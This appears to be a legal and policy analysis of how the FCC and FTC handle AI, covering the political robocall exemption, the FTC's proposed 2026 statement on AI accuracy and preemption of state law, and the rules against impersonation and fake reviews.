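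Opponents focused on the harm to voters. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, a statement from the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer (2026) warned of more unwanted calls and of deepfakes imitating familiar voices. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted a "tsunami of robocalls and misinformation," Swenson reported. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a nonprofit policy institute, worried that an AI agent might make false promises about a candidate in conversation. Laws against voter intimidation and some kinds of election deception would still have applied, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another nonprofit, thought the change could weaken a major deterrent to bad actors.

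The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) also objected that there was no workable definition of a political call. That objection is serious because a fundraiser could present a commercial pitch or a scam as political, and the people it called would lose their right to sue over the lack of consent.

The FCC could probably grant much of this request legally. Congress expressly delegated the power to make exemptions to the FCC, so the agency could decide within the statute's limits. The condition about cost could still be an obstacle. When the FCC exempted package notices, it required that they not count against a customer's plan limits, and a campaign calling millions of strangers would have to meet a similar condition or persuade the FCC to relax it.

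A judge who accepted Club for Growth's First Amendment complaint about unequal treatment might remove the exemption for deliveries instead of adding one for political calls. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants who wanted to call cell phones argued that Congress had unconstitutionally favored other speech by exempting calls to collect debts owed to the government. The Supreme Court agreed, but it struck down only the exemption and left the restriction on robocalls in place. An exemption for political calls alone would also favor some speech because of its content, and an excluded caller could challenge it on that ground.

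The FCC accepted comments until October 5 and replies until October 19, 15 days before the election. It could have acted right after that, because an exemption granted by order needs no separate rulemaking. On October 30 EPIC was still urging the agency to deny the petition, and the FCC does not appear to have ruled on it since.

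## Issuing a policy statement: the FTC on AI accuracy and state law

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement with a much wider aim than the FCC's ruling on cloned voices, which interpreted one word in one statute. The FTC wanted to warn AI companies that secretly steering their systems away from accuracy deceives consumers, and to tell states that federal law overrides some of their AI laws. Yet a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give, according to the law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026).

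### How a policy statement works

The federal appeals court in Washington gave the standard account of policy statements in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Federal Power Commission* (1974). During a natural gas shortage, the commission had announced which customers it thought pipelines should cut off first, without asking for public comment. The court held that comment was not required because the announcement did not bind any pipeline. If the commission applied the policy in a later proceeding, it would have to defend it there as if it had never published the statement.

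A policy statement can end up shaping the law, as two from the FTC did even though neither bound anyone when the agency published it. In 1983 the FTC issued a statement setting out a test for deceptive business practices, and the next year it applied the test to Cliffdale Associates, which sold a device that supposedly saved gasoline. Courts have used the test ever since. When Congress limited the FTC's power over "unfair" practices in 1994, it took the limits largely from a statement the agency had issued in 1980.

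Agencies are tempted to skip public comment by calling a rule a policy statement. Courts check for this by asking whether the document imposes duties on people outside the agency and whether the agency remains free to decide each case differently.

The FDA failed the second part in *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987). It had announced that it would act against corn containing more than 20 parts per billion of aflatoxin, a poison that mold produces. The FDA described this as enforcement policy, but it wrote as though any corn above the limit was illegal, and it expected producers who wanted to go above it to get an exception. The judges concluded that the FDA had bound itself and should have sought comments first.

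Some courts also look at what officials do in practice. When the Obama administration offered to defer the deportation of many parents of US citizens, it said officials would judge each case individually. In *Texas v. United States* (2015), an appeals court doubted this because officials had refused only about 5 percent of applications under a similar earlier program. The court held that the plan was probably a rule, and a 4–4 split in the Supreme Court left that decision in place.

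Pressure to follow a policy statement does not by itself make it a rule. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), mining companies complained that states felt obliged to follow EPA guidance on water pollution from coal mines. The judges found that the states and the companies could legally ignore the guidance, so they refused to review it. An agency can therefore influence an industry through a policy statement that nobody can challenge until the agency uses it against someone.

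### The order behind the proposal

President Trump set the subject of the FTC's 2026 policy statement in Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025. The order gave the FTC's chairman 90 days to issue a statement explaining when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models." Trump singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as a law that might force AI models to produce false results. He had taken a similar position in July 2025, when he barred federal agencies from buying models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

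The FTC released its proposal on July 1, 2026, nearly four months late. Both remaining commissioners, who are Republicans, approved it, and the FTC described it in its announcement as a response to the president's order. The proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on July 7, and the public had until July 31 to comment. BCLP called the request for comments "curious," since policy statements do not require them.

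The Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. The proposal shows what the two commissioners thought in July, and they could still revise or drop it.

### The deception theory

Under the 1983 test, a practice is deceptive if it involves a representation or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and that is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was misled.

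According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the FTC maintained that AI companies represent to their customers, "explicitly and implicitly," that they will deliver output that "faithfully and accurately achieves users' stated objectives," as far as technology and resources allow. The implicit representation comes partly from the product's purpose. The law firm blog Inside Privacy (2026) explains that the FTC regards AI systems as tools for solving problems and providing information, so customers expect them to try to do that well.

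The FTC then reasoned that a reasonable customer would not suspect a hidden aim. Its example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the company considers "historical injustices." Materiality is the easiest part of the test to meet, because the FTC presumes that claims about a product's central features matter to buyers, and accuracy is central to anything people use to look up facts.

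The 2026 proposal goes further than the FTC's earlier AI cases, which concerned claims about what a product could do. In 2025, the FTC accused Workado of advertising a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, a claim the FTC could check, when tests put its accuracy at 53 percent on general text. Under the 2026 proposal, the FTC infers a general promise, and the deception is the company's failure to disclose why it designed the system as it did.

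AI models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods with confidence. The FTC does not consider this deceptive when it results from the limits of the technology. It also accepts that a company can avoid deception by being open about its aims.

| What the company does | The FTC's proposed view |
|---|---|
| Its chatbot invents a court case because of the technology's limits | Not deceptive by itself |
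| It misstates how often such errors happen | May be deceptive |
| It secretly trains the model to slant factual answers | May be deceptive |
| It slants answers and mentions this only in its terms of service | May still be deceptive |
| It slants answers and tells users prominently and repeatedly | Can avoid liability |
| It secretly changes answers to comply with a state law | May be deceptive, and the state law is no excuse |

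A disclosure has to change what users expect, so a single notice may not be enough if later advertising contradicts it. Arnold & Porter asks whether a company could simply state that it designs its system to comply with the law, including laws against discrimination. The FTC did not answer that question, although that statement would be the most natural disclosure for many companies.

Arnold & Porter notes that, under this theory, any business that adapts a leading model for its own customers, not just a large developer, could face an inquiry over the model's behavior, even though it has little control over how the model works.

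### Is undisclosed steering deceptive?

The FTC's claim that deception law applies to AI is well founded. Sayyed (2026), commenting for the think tank TechFreedom, treats it as settled and consistent with decades of FTC practice. A hidden objective can deceive people even if every sentence the system produces is true. For example, the FTC would need no new legal theory to bring a case over a shopping assistant that promises to find the best vacuum cleaner but secretly favors manufacturers that pay its developer. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a foreign policy think tank, adds that people now use AI for financial, legal and medical guidance, so the integrity of these systems is a consumer protection issue.

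The argument is harder to make when the hidden objective is a point of view. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), objected that nobody can measure the accuracy of a chatbot as a whole. The errors of a system that reads medical scans can be counted because the right answers are known, but a chatbot handles an almost unlimited range of requests, many of which have no single correct answer. After a model's first round of training on text, developers also train it to hold a conversation and to give answers people prefer, and they make choices at each step. The groups concluded that there is no unaltered version of the model for a company to return to.

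That argument works against a general standard of accuracy, but not in every case. Training a model to give a false date for a historical event, for example, would make it inaccurate by anyone's standard. Few real disputes are this clear, though, and the FTC conceded in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw."

The digital rights groups also pointed out that the FTC cited no survey or complaint data on what consumers expect from AI, and Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, made a similar objection. The FTC did quote advertising. xAI has described its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion," and Anthropic has described its chatbot Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure." The groups argued that these promises differ, which suggests that customers can tell the products apart and do not assume they all work the same way.

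An agency can publish a policy statement without surveying consumers. But if the FTC sued a company, it would have to show what that company had promised. If the promise was only implied, the FTC would often need evidence of how consumers understood the advertising. It would probably have a stronger case against a company that advertised neutral answers than against one that merely offered a helpful assistant.

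### The free speech objection

The digital rights groups mainly argued that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what its model will say. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's decisions about which posts to display as the platform's own expression. They compared the policy to a hypothetical one for newspapers, which would require any paper that put an undisclosed ideology ahead of accuracy to change its editing or print a disclaimer that satisfied the government.

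Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That argument works for advertising but less well for the disclaimer, because the FTC would be asking a company to describe its own values as a departure from accuracy. Courts usually let the government require disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial, and this one would be neither. The digital rights groups suggested that a requirement to publish a model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it, might survive a challenge more easily because the text already exists and is neutral.

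The FTC's examples further weakened its position. The commissioners warned about companies that pursue "equity" or correct historical injustices but gave no comparable example from the other side of politics. A court that saw this as hostility to one viewpoint would very likely rule against the agency. The digital rights groups also said that the FTC had never investigated xAI, although the company or its owner, Elon Musk, had altered Grok's answers several times. In one episode, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions.

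AI systems raise the speech problem to different degrees. The ACLU (2026) distinguished uses of AI that are protected speech from uses that are not. A chatbot's essay is much closer to a newspaper than a tenant-screening score is. The FTC's proposal covers both, though the state laws it objects to deal mainly with systems like the tenant score.

Some opponents share the administration's dislike of state AI laws. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed in its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) that states were creating a patchwork of rules, and cited a count of more than 1,800 pending AI measures, most of them in the states. It feared that companies would build their products to satisfy the strictest large state. But it opposed what it called "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC and thought Congress should write the national rules.

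Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was more cautious in his 2024 Rytr dissent, which Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC*. The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, since Rytr's customers would have done the deceiving, while here the developer would. But Ferguson wanted proof of injury in 2024 and accepted an inferred promise in 2026.

The FTC has overreached in a similar way before. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the agency's 1978 plan to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children. Critics mocked the FTC as a "national nanny," and Congress cut back its powers.

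### Colorado's revised law

By the time the FTC published its proposal, Colorado had already replaced the law Trump complained about. The original act, passed in 2024, gave AI companies broad duties to prevent discriminatory results, including disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than another. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had repealed those rules. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, became law on May 14, 2026, and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

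The new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers must give documentation to the businesses that use their systems, and those businesses must notify the people affected. When someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, the new law divides fault between the developer and the business. A developer is responsible only for uses it intended, advertised or otherwise supported.

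The FTC knew of the change and also objected to the revised law, because a developer could still be liable for discrimination resulting from a customer's use of its product. The FTC thought a company "might be tempted" to alter its system's output to reduce that risk. The commissioners identified no provision that requires a company to give a false answer. The digital rights groups considered it inaccurate to describe the law as a demand to suppress accuracy.

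A developer of software that ranks job applicants might find that the rankings favor men because past hiring did, and adjust the software to remove the effect. If the rankings were only repeating an old prejudice, the adjustment makes them better at identifying good employees, so the developer has not suppressed accuracy. If the adjustment makes the predictions slightly worse, an employer who wasn't told might have a complaint. But the documentation Colorado requires would be an obvious place to tell the employer, so obeying the state law could help the developer satisfy the FTC.

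Civil rights groups had particular reason to worry about the proposed statement because it could make companies wary of testing for bias and correcting it. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations urged the FTC to withdraw the statement.

### Can a document that binds nobody displace state law?

The FTC admitted that its statute does not expressly preempt state law, so it relied on implied preemption. Under that doctrine, federal law can displace state law when a person cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the commissioners wrote that a state law requiring an AI firm to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with the purpose of the FTC Act.

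This is right as a general principle. If a state ordered companies to lie to consumers, the federal ban on deception would prevail even without a policy statement. The disagreement is about whether any state has such a law. EPIC (2026) denied that a company could violate the FTC Act by complying with state AI laws.

The FTC's exception for disclosure makes a conflict with state law hard to find. If a company can adjust its system as a state requires and avoid deceiving users by telling them about it, it can obey both laws. Obeying both would be impossible only if the state also required the company to keep the adjustment secret. The FTC could instead use the second kind of implied preemption and argue that laws like Colorado's make hidden steering more likely, because companies would struggle to explain every adjustment. A judge would probably want more than that, since nearly any regulation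 gives some company a reason to hide something.

Even if there were a conflict, the policy statement would add little to the case for preemption. The Supreme Court has let agencies displace state law through binding regulations, within powers that Congress delegated. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it gave no weight to the FDA's view, stated in the introduction to a regulation, that federal law preempted state suits over inadequate drug warnings. A musician who had lost an arm to a badly administered drug had brought such a suit, and the manufacturer cited the FDA's view in its defense. The Court rejected that view partly because the agency had reversed its long-standing position without letting the states comment on the change.

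The FTC asked for comments, a step that BCLP found curious. The best explanation may be that doing so avoided one of the FDA's mistakes. The other problem remained, because the FTC would be announcing its view for the first time, on instructions from the White House. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would give the statement only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

The FTC has failed to preempt state law even with a binding rule. In 1989 it adopted a regulation to stop states from enforcing certain limits on optometrists, such as bans on opening branch offices. An appeals court struck it down in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), holding that Congress had not given the agency power over states acting as sovereigns. The 2026 theory differs because the FTC would pursue companies and leave the courts to decide what happens to the state law. But the 1990 decision suggests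 that judges will want a clear sign from Congress before letting the FTC override state legislation. The digital rights groups made the same argument under the major questions doctrine.

They also recalled a 2005 policy statement in which the FCC set out principles for an open internet and noted that it was not adopting rules. Three years later, the FCC used the principles in an order against Comcast, which had interfered with customers' file sharing. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), a federal appeals court threw out the order because the FCC could not tie it to any duty in its statute. The court said that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority."

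The FTC's commissioners wrote cautiously, saying for instance that undisclosed steering "may deceive" consumers. That caution should persuade a court that the document is a genuine policy statement, but it also means the document cannot override state law. If the FTC rewrote it to bind companies and states, a court would probably treat it as a rule, and the FTC can make rules about deceptive practices only through the longer procedure that Congress requires.

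The statement could still matter in practice. A company that Colorado sued could cite the statement to argue that the FTC Act protects it. The Justice Department, which Trump ordered to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, could cite it too. Companies may also change their products to avoid an expensive investigation. The law firm Steptoe, in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026), was already advising them to consider whether complying with state AI laws could affect what users expect.

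### The FCC's attempt

The FCC raised the same issue earlier, under a statute that is better suited to preemption than the FTC's but less suited to AI. Section 253 of the Communications Act forbids states to "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone from providing a telecommunications service, and directs the FCC to preempt any state requirement that does so, after public notice and comment. In September 2025 the FCC opened an inquiry into state and local barriers to building wired networks and asked whether state AI laws might be among them.

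Twenty-three state attorneys general replied that the FCC had no authority to preempt state AI laws. They had the stronger argument. Section 253 protects telecommunications services, and under the Sixth Circuit's net neutrality decision, internet access is not one, a result the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had favored. A chatbot that people use over the internet is even less like a telecommunications service. Section 253 also preserves state requirements that protect consumers and public safety, as long as they do not favor one competitor over another.

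The FCC's inquiry changed nothing, and under section 253 the agency could probably do no more than preempt a particular state law that stopped a phone company from using AI to run its network.

Trump's Executive Order 14365 also directed the FCC's chairman, once the Commerce Department had identified burdensome state AI laws, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC does not appear to have adopted such a standard. To do so, it would need authority to regulate companies that develop AI models, and no provision of the Communications Act obviously grants it. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a net neutrality case, an appeals court held that the FCC cannot preempt state law where it lacks authority to regulate.

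The order suggests that its drafters saw the limits of agency power. In it, Trump also asked the staff to prepare a legislative proposal for a uniform national AI law that would preempt conflicting state laws. The digital rights groups argued that he would not have needed one if agencies could preempt those laws themselves.

### Who directs an independent agency?

Congress gave the FTC some independence from the White House. Commissioners serve fixed terms, and the statute allows the president to remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after President Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner over policy differences.

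President Trump challenged this arrangement in Executive Order 14215, of February 2025, which required independent agencies to send their significant regulations to the White House for review. He also declared in the order that his and the attorney general's legal opinions control every executive branch employee, including in regulations, guidance and court filings. Under that order, FTC officials who thought the president had misread the FTC Act could not publish a policy statement that adopted their own reading.

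Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two Democratic commissioners Trump fired the next month, sued and won in the lower courts. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it" (Schonfeld, 2026, *Supreme Court strengthens Trump's firing power at independent agencies*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor said in dissent that the decision left the president with "far greater power than ever before." Schonfeld expected the ruling to affect about two dozen agencies.

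The FTC published its proposed statement two days after the ruling. The commissioners had been working from the president's order since December, so the ruling did not cause the statement. But the ruling did settle that a commissioner who refused to carry out such an order could be fired.

Supporters of presidential control see this as democratic accountability, because voters elect the president but not the commissioners. The president can now effectively decide which cases the FTC pursues and how it uses its discretion. But the Court's ruling did not change the agency's powers. An executive order binds officials but not judges, so a court reading the FTC Act owes the president's interpretation no more deference than the FTC's.

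Presidential control may even reduce the influence of an agency's guidance. Under Skidmore, courts give more weight to guidance that shows expertise, careful reasoning and consistency. A policy statement that an agency wrote on the president's orders shows less expertise and careful reasoning, and one that will probably change with the next president is not very consistent. The digital rights groups warned that a later commission could use the same theory against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

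The effects differ among the three agencies. The FCC's statute has no explicit limit on removing commissioners, and Carr told a Senate committee in December 2025 that the FCC was not independent. The effect on the FEC could be greater, because if every commissioner had to adopt the president's reading of election law, the four-vote requirement would no longer protect the other party. The Democratic National Committee sued over Executive Order 14215 for this reason, but a federal judge dismissed the case in June 2025 because the president had not yet told the FEC how to read the law.

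## Writing a binding rule: the FTC on impersonation and the FCC on political ads

An agency that wants to bind companies, not just warn them, has to write a legislative rule. When the FTC defines an unfair or deceptive practice by rule, it has to follow the procedure in section 18 of the FTC Act, which is slower than ordinary notice and comment. In 2024 the agency finished two section 18 rules that matter for AI, one against impersonating businesses and government agencies and one against fake reviews. Neither rule's text mentions AI. The FTC met serious resistance only when it tried to extend the impersonation rule to companies whose tools impersonators use.

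### Section 18, step by step

The notice of the final Impersonation Rule in the Federal Register (2024) shows how the procedure works in an easy case.

| Step | What the law requires | What the FTC did |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Describe the problem and possible approaches, and invite comments | Published on December 23, 2021; 164 comments |
| Proposed rule | Publish the text, with reason to believe the practice is prevalent | Published on October 17, 2022; 78 comments |
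| Informal hearing | Let interested people speak, and allow cross-examination on disputed facts that need resolving | Held by video on May 4, 2023; 14 speakers, no cross-examination |
| Final rule | Explain how common the practice is, why it is unfair or deceptive, and the rule's economic effect | Announced on February 15, 2024; in force from April 1 |
| Court review | Allow 60 days for a challenge in a federal appeals court | Nobody appears to have challenged the rule |

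No commenter thought the FTC should abandon the project, yet the rule took 27 months from the advance notice to its effective date.

The FTC can show that a practice is prevalent by pointing to orders it has already issued against the practice or to other information that indicates a widespread pattern. Impersonation scams had filled its complaint database for years, so prevalence was easy to show. It is harder to show for a new use of AI, which has to become common before the FTC can propose a rule. The FTC avoided that difficulty by defining the practice as falsely posing as a business or government agency, whatever the method. It declined a request to name faked caller ID numbers in the rule, reasoning that it did not need to list particular kinds of impersonation. The rule therefore covers a scammer who clones a bank employee's voice, and the FTC never had to prove that voice cloning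 was widespread.

A court can set aside a section 18 rule if substantial evidence in the record does not support it, or if the FTC limited cross-examination in a way that kept important facts from coming out. Courts also enforce the procedure strictly. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the "Click-to-Cancel" rule, which would have made subscriptions easier to end, because the FTC had not published the preliminary cost-benefit analysis required for rules that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The FTC had estimated a smaller effect, but the judge who presided over its own hearing disagreed. The agency had begun work on the rule in 2019, and in March 2026 it started over with a new advance notice, according to Wiley Rein's *FTC Seeks Comment on Updates to Negative Option Marketing Rule* (2026).

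### What a rule adds after AMG Capital

According to the FTC, pretending to be the tax authorities to get money out of people had always violated the FTC Act. The rule changed what the agency could do about it.

The reason is *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Section 13(b) of the FTC's statute lets the agency ask a court for an injunction, and for decades the FTC had also used it to recover money for consumers. Under that section, a court had ordered Scott Tucker, whose payday lending business misled borrowers, to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) authorizes only injunctions.

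The FTC now depends mostly on section 19 to get refunds. If the defendant hasn't broken a rule, the agency has to try the case before its own administrative law judge, issue a final order and defend it through any appeal. It then has to file a second case in federal court and prove that the defendant's conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. If the defendant broke a rule, the FTC can skip all of that and sue for refunds at once. The agency described its aim as "a shorter, faster and more efficient path for recovery of money" (quoted in JD Supra, 2024).

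A rule also lets the government seek civil penalties for a first offense. The FTC set the maximum at $53,088 per violation in January 2025. To collect penalties, the government has to show that the violator knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the rule prohibited the conduct.

Between the date the rule took effect and late October 2026, the FTC won more than $80 million for consumers and took down 19 websites that impersonated the agency, Newsroom America reported. That sum is small compared with the $3.5 billion people reported losing to imposter scams of all kinds in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC (2026). Faster lawsuits help only when the FTC can find the scammer and the scammer still has the money.

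Under the best-reading test, the FTC's impersonation rule is about as safe as an agency rule can be. Congress expressly told the FTC to define deceptive practices, and falsely claiming to be a government agency or a business is deceptive on any reading of the word.

### Impersonating individuals

The same day it announced the final rule, the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals. The proposal, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on March 1, 2024, mainly targeted romance scams and grandparent scams. In the first, a stranger feigns love online and then asks for money. In the second, a caller poses as a grandchild who urgently needs cash, perhaps for bail. From 2019 through 2023, consumers reported 307,370 romance scams, with losses of about $4.98 billion, and 152,696 scams by people posing as family or friends, with losses of about $339 million.

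AI was part of the reason for the proposal. According to the FTC, Lina Khan, then its chair, said that fraudsters were using AI to impersonate people "with eerie precision and at a much wider scale." The commissioners explained in an endnote that the ban would cover voice cloning used to impersonate a person in the ways the rule describes.

The ban would apply to anyone who "materially and falsely" poses as an individual, "real or fictitious," in commerce. The FTC needed to include fictitious individuals because romance scammers usually invent the person they pretend to be. But read literally, the wording might also cover a sales chatbot that claims to be a woman named Anna, if customers would have acted differently had they known it was software. Like the rest of the FTC Act, the ban would not cover most campaign deepfakes.

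This part of the proposal would probably survive a challenge as easily as the original rule. Several companies and trade groups that opposed the rest of the proposal supported it.

### Suppliers who should have known

The rest of the proposal would have made it illegal to provide goods or services "with knowledge or reason to know" that someone will use them for impersonation. The FTC gave the example of an AI platform that creates images, video or text. According to Legal Dive, the provision could also reach payment platforms.

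The FTC had already tried this in a 2022 proposal, which banned supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of impersonation, the theory it later used against Rytr. The proposal did not mention the supplier's knowledge. Most of the 22 comments on the idea supported it, some because many scammers work abroad, beyond the reach of American courts, but buy services from American companies. But even supporters worried that a phone company could be liable for a customer it had no reason to suspect. The FTC left the provision out of the final rule and proposed the new version with the knowledge standard.

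A company that sells voice-cloning software has actual knowledge if a bank warns it that a particular customer is cloning the voices of the bank's staff to defraud account holders. It has "reason to know", a lower standard, if the facts it has would lead a reasonable person to the same conclusion, for instance because one account has cloned dozens of strangers' voices and used each of them to ask for bail money. Nearly every company that sells voice cloning knows that some of its customers are scammers without knowing which ones, and the proposed text does not settle whether that would be enough.

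The FTC argued that "reason to know" was not new, because its rules on home insulation and franchises already contain similar language. But a store that sells insulation with a false rating on the label repeats the false claim to its customers, while a company that sells voice-cloning software usually makes no false claim.

The same difference weakened the proposal's legal basis. Congress expressly allowed the FTC to punish people who assist telemarketing fraud, but the commissioners acknowledged that it gave them no such power over other kinds of fraud. They relied instead on decisions that hold a supplier directly responsible for deception, including one that describes a supplier who "passes on a false or misleading representation" with reason to expect that it may deceive consumers. The proposed rule kept the requirement about the supplier's knowledge but did not require a false representation.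 The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, objected that the FTC's record contained no incident of a supplier passing on such a representation.

This was the opponents' best argument. The FTC could have cited a 1952 appeals court decision that anyone who gives another person "a means of consummating a fraud" violates the Act. But Congress let the FTC define practices that *are* unfair or deceptive, and since *Loper Bright* judges decide which practices fit that description. Continuing to serve a known scammer probably does, since helping a known thief is unfair even if the supplier never lies. It is much less clear that a supplier acts unfairly or deceptively when it merely should have noticed the scam, and the FTC had covered both kinds of supplier in the same sentence.

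Other opponents focused on the practical effects. The FTC maintained that the amendments would impose no compliance costs, because supplying the means of fraud was already illegal. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in generative AI, disputed this and predicted harm from the "reason to know" standard. The trade groups TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association thought the provision might oblige companies to police misuse and might discourage useful products that scammers could also use. The opponents were right about the costs, because a company that faces penalties for what it should have noticed will pay people to look for misuse. The FTC could have argued that this monitoring was worth the cost, but it had not tried to estimate it.

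TechFreedom also asked whether section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for other people's content, covers AI tools.

Under section 18, these objections could also affect the rulemaking procedure. Six commenters presented their points as disputed issues of fact, and the Consumer Technology Association asked to cross-examine witnesses. If the FTC had accepted any of the issues as material and necessary to resolve, the informal hearing would have become more like a trial. On December 26, the FTC announced in the Federal Register (2024) that it would not go ahead with the supplier provision "at this time." It could then find that no disputed issues of fact remained, and it scheduled a hearing on the impersonation of individuals for January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office.

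The FTC does not appear to have adopted either part of the extension since then. In September 2026 it still called the regulation the rule on impersonation of "government and businesses."

### From AI tools to advertising platforms

On September 24, 2026, the FTC asked for comments on updating the rule to address online platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams (FTC, 2026). The agency is concerned about ad optimization, in which a platform's software works out who is most likely to respond to an ad and shows it to them. It wrote that platforms profit from this service "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate," according to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026). Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the agency as saying that tech companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk."

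The commissioners who took this step had set aside the order against Rytr nine months earlier. The two positions can be reconciled because Rytr's customers decided what to do with its drafts, whereas a platform's own software determines who sees the fake ad. The FTC could therefore treat the platform's conduct as an unfair practice without relying on the supplier theory. Platforms would probably answer that section 230 protects their decisions about which ads to show.

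The FTC has not proposed text for a new rule and may respond in some other way, as Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026) points out. If a new rule took as long as the original, it would take effect around the end of 2028.

### The fake reviews rule

The FTC had an easier time with its rule on consumer reviews. All five commissioners approved it in August 2024, and it took effect that October. The rule forbids a business to write, create or sell a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists or used the product, or what the reviewer thought of it. It also forbids a business to buy reviews of its own products that it knew or should have known were false in these ways. When it announced the rule, the FTC gave AI-generated reviews as an example of reviews by people who do not exist.

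A restaurant owner who posts reviews from 50 invented diners breaks the FTC's rule on fake reviews, whether the owner or a chatbot wrote them. The company that makes the chatbot probably does not, because the rule defines a consumer review as one published on a website or platform for reviews, and a draft on a customer's screen has not been published. This helps explain why, six weeks after announcing the rule, the FTC based its case against Rytr on the statute alone.

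A court would have little trouble upholding the central ban, because a review by an invented customer is a false statement meant to sell something. The knowledge standard is also easier to defend here than in the supplier proposal, because the business that "should have known" is the one that paid for the false reviews and profited from them.

### The FCC's proposal on political ads

In July 2024 the FCC proposed a disclosure rule for AI-generated content in political ads. Radio and television stations, along with cable, satellite television and satellite radio companies, would have had to ask each buyer of political ad time whether the ad contained such content. If it did, they would have had to announce this on the air and, as the Congressional Research Service explains, record it in the "political file," the public record that stations keep of their political advertising contracts.

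The proposal went further than election law by covering ads about issues as well as candidates, whoever paid for them. A super PAC's deepfake would have needed the announcement. But the proposal left out social media and streaming services, over which the FCC has little authority, so a campaign could have run the same video online without a label.

The definition of AI-generated content was also broad, covering images, audio or video made with computational technology that depict a person or an event. An ad with an AI-generated sunset over a crowd might have carried the same announcement as one with a fabricated confession, so viewers would have learned that an ad contained AI-generated content but not whether any of it was false.

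The FEC's Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, objected before the FCC had published the proposal. He wrote to FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel on June 3 that the rules would intrude on the FEC's jurisdiction and could cause confusion before the general election. Three days later the FEC's Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, wrote that the FCC could contribute its expertise in telecommunications.

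Cooksey's objection on jurisdiction is weaker than it sounds. Congress gave the FEC exclusive power over civil enforcement of the Federal Election Campaign Act, but the FCC was not proposing to enforce that act. Political ads on television already have to satisfy both the FEC's disclaimer rules and the FCC's sponsor identification rules. His warning about confusion was more convincing, because the FEC was then considering its own response to AI ads. In September it decided not to write a rule.

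The commission approved the proposal by three votes to two. Brendan Carr, one of the Republicans who voted against it, argued that Congress had not given the FCC authority over AI in political ads. He also objected to changing the rules for political speech so close to an election, and thought voters would be confused if broadcast ads carried a label that identical online ads did not.

### Did the FCC have the authority?

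The FCC relied mainly on section 303(r) of the Communications Act, which lets it make rules "necessary to carry out" the Act. It combined this with broadcasters' general duty to serve the public interest and with section 315, which Congress expanded in 2002 and which requires the political file. For satellite television companies, it cited a provision that lets it impose public interest duties on them.

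None of these provisions mentions how an advertiser made an ad. Section 315 lists what the political file must contain, including the price, the time of broadcast and the buyer's name. The FCC could argue that the list is a minimum, and a judge might accept a small addition to a file that stations already keep.

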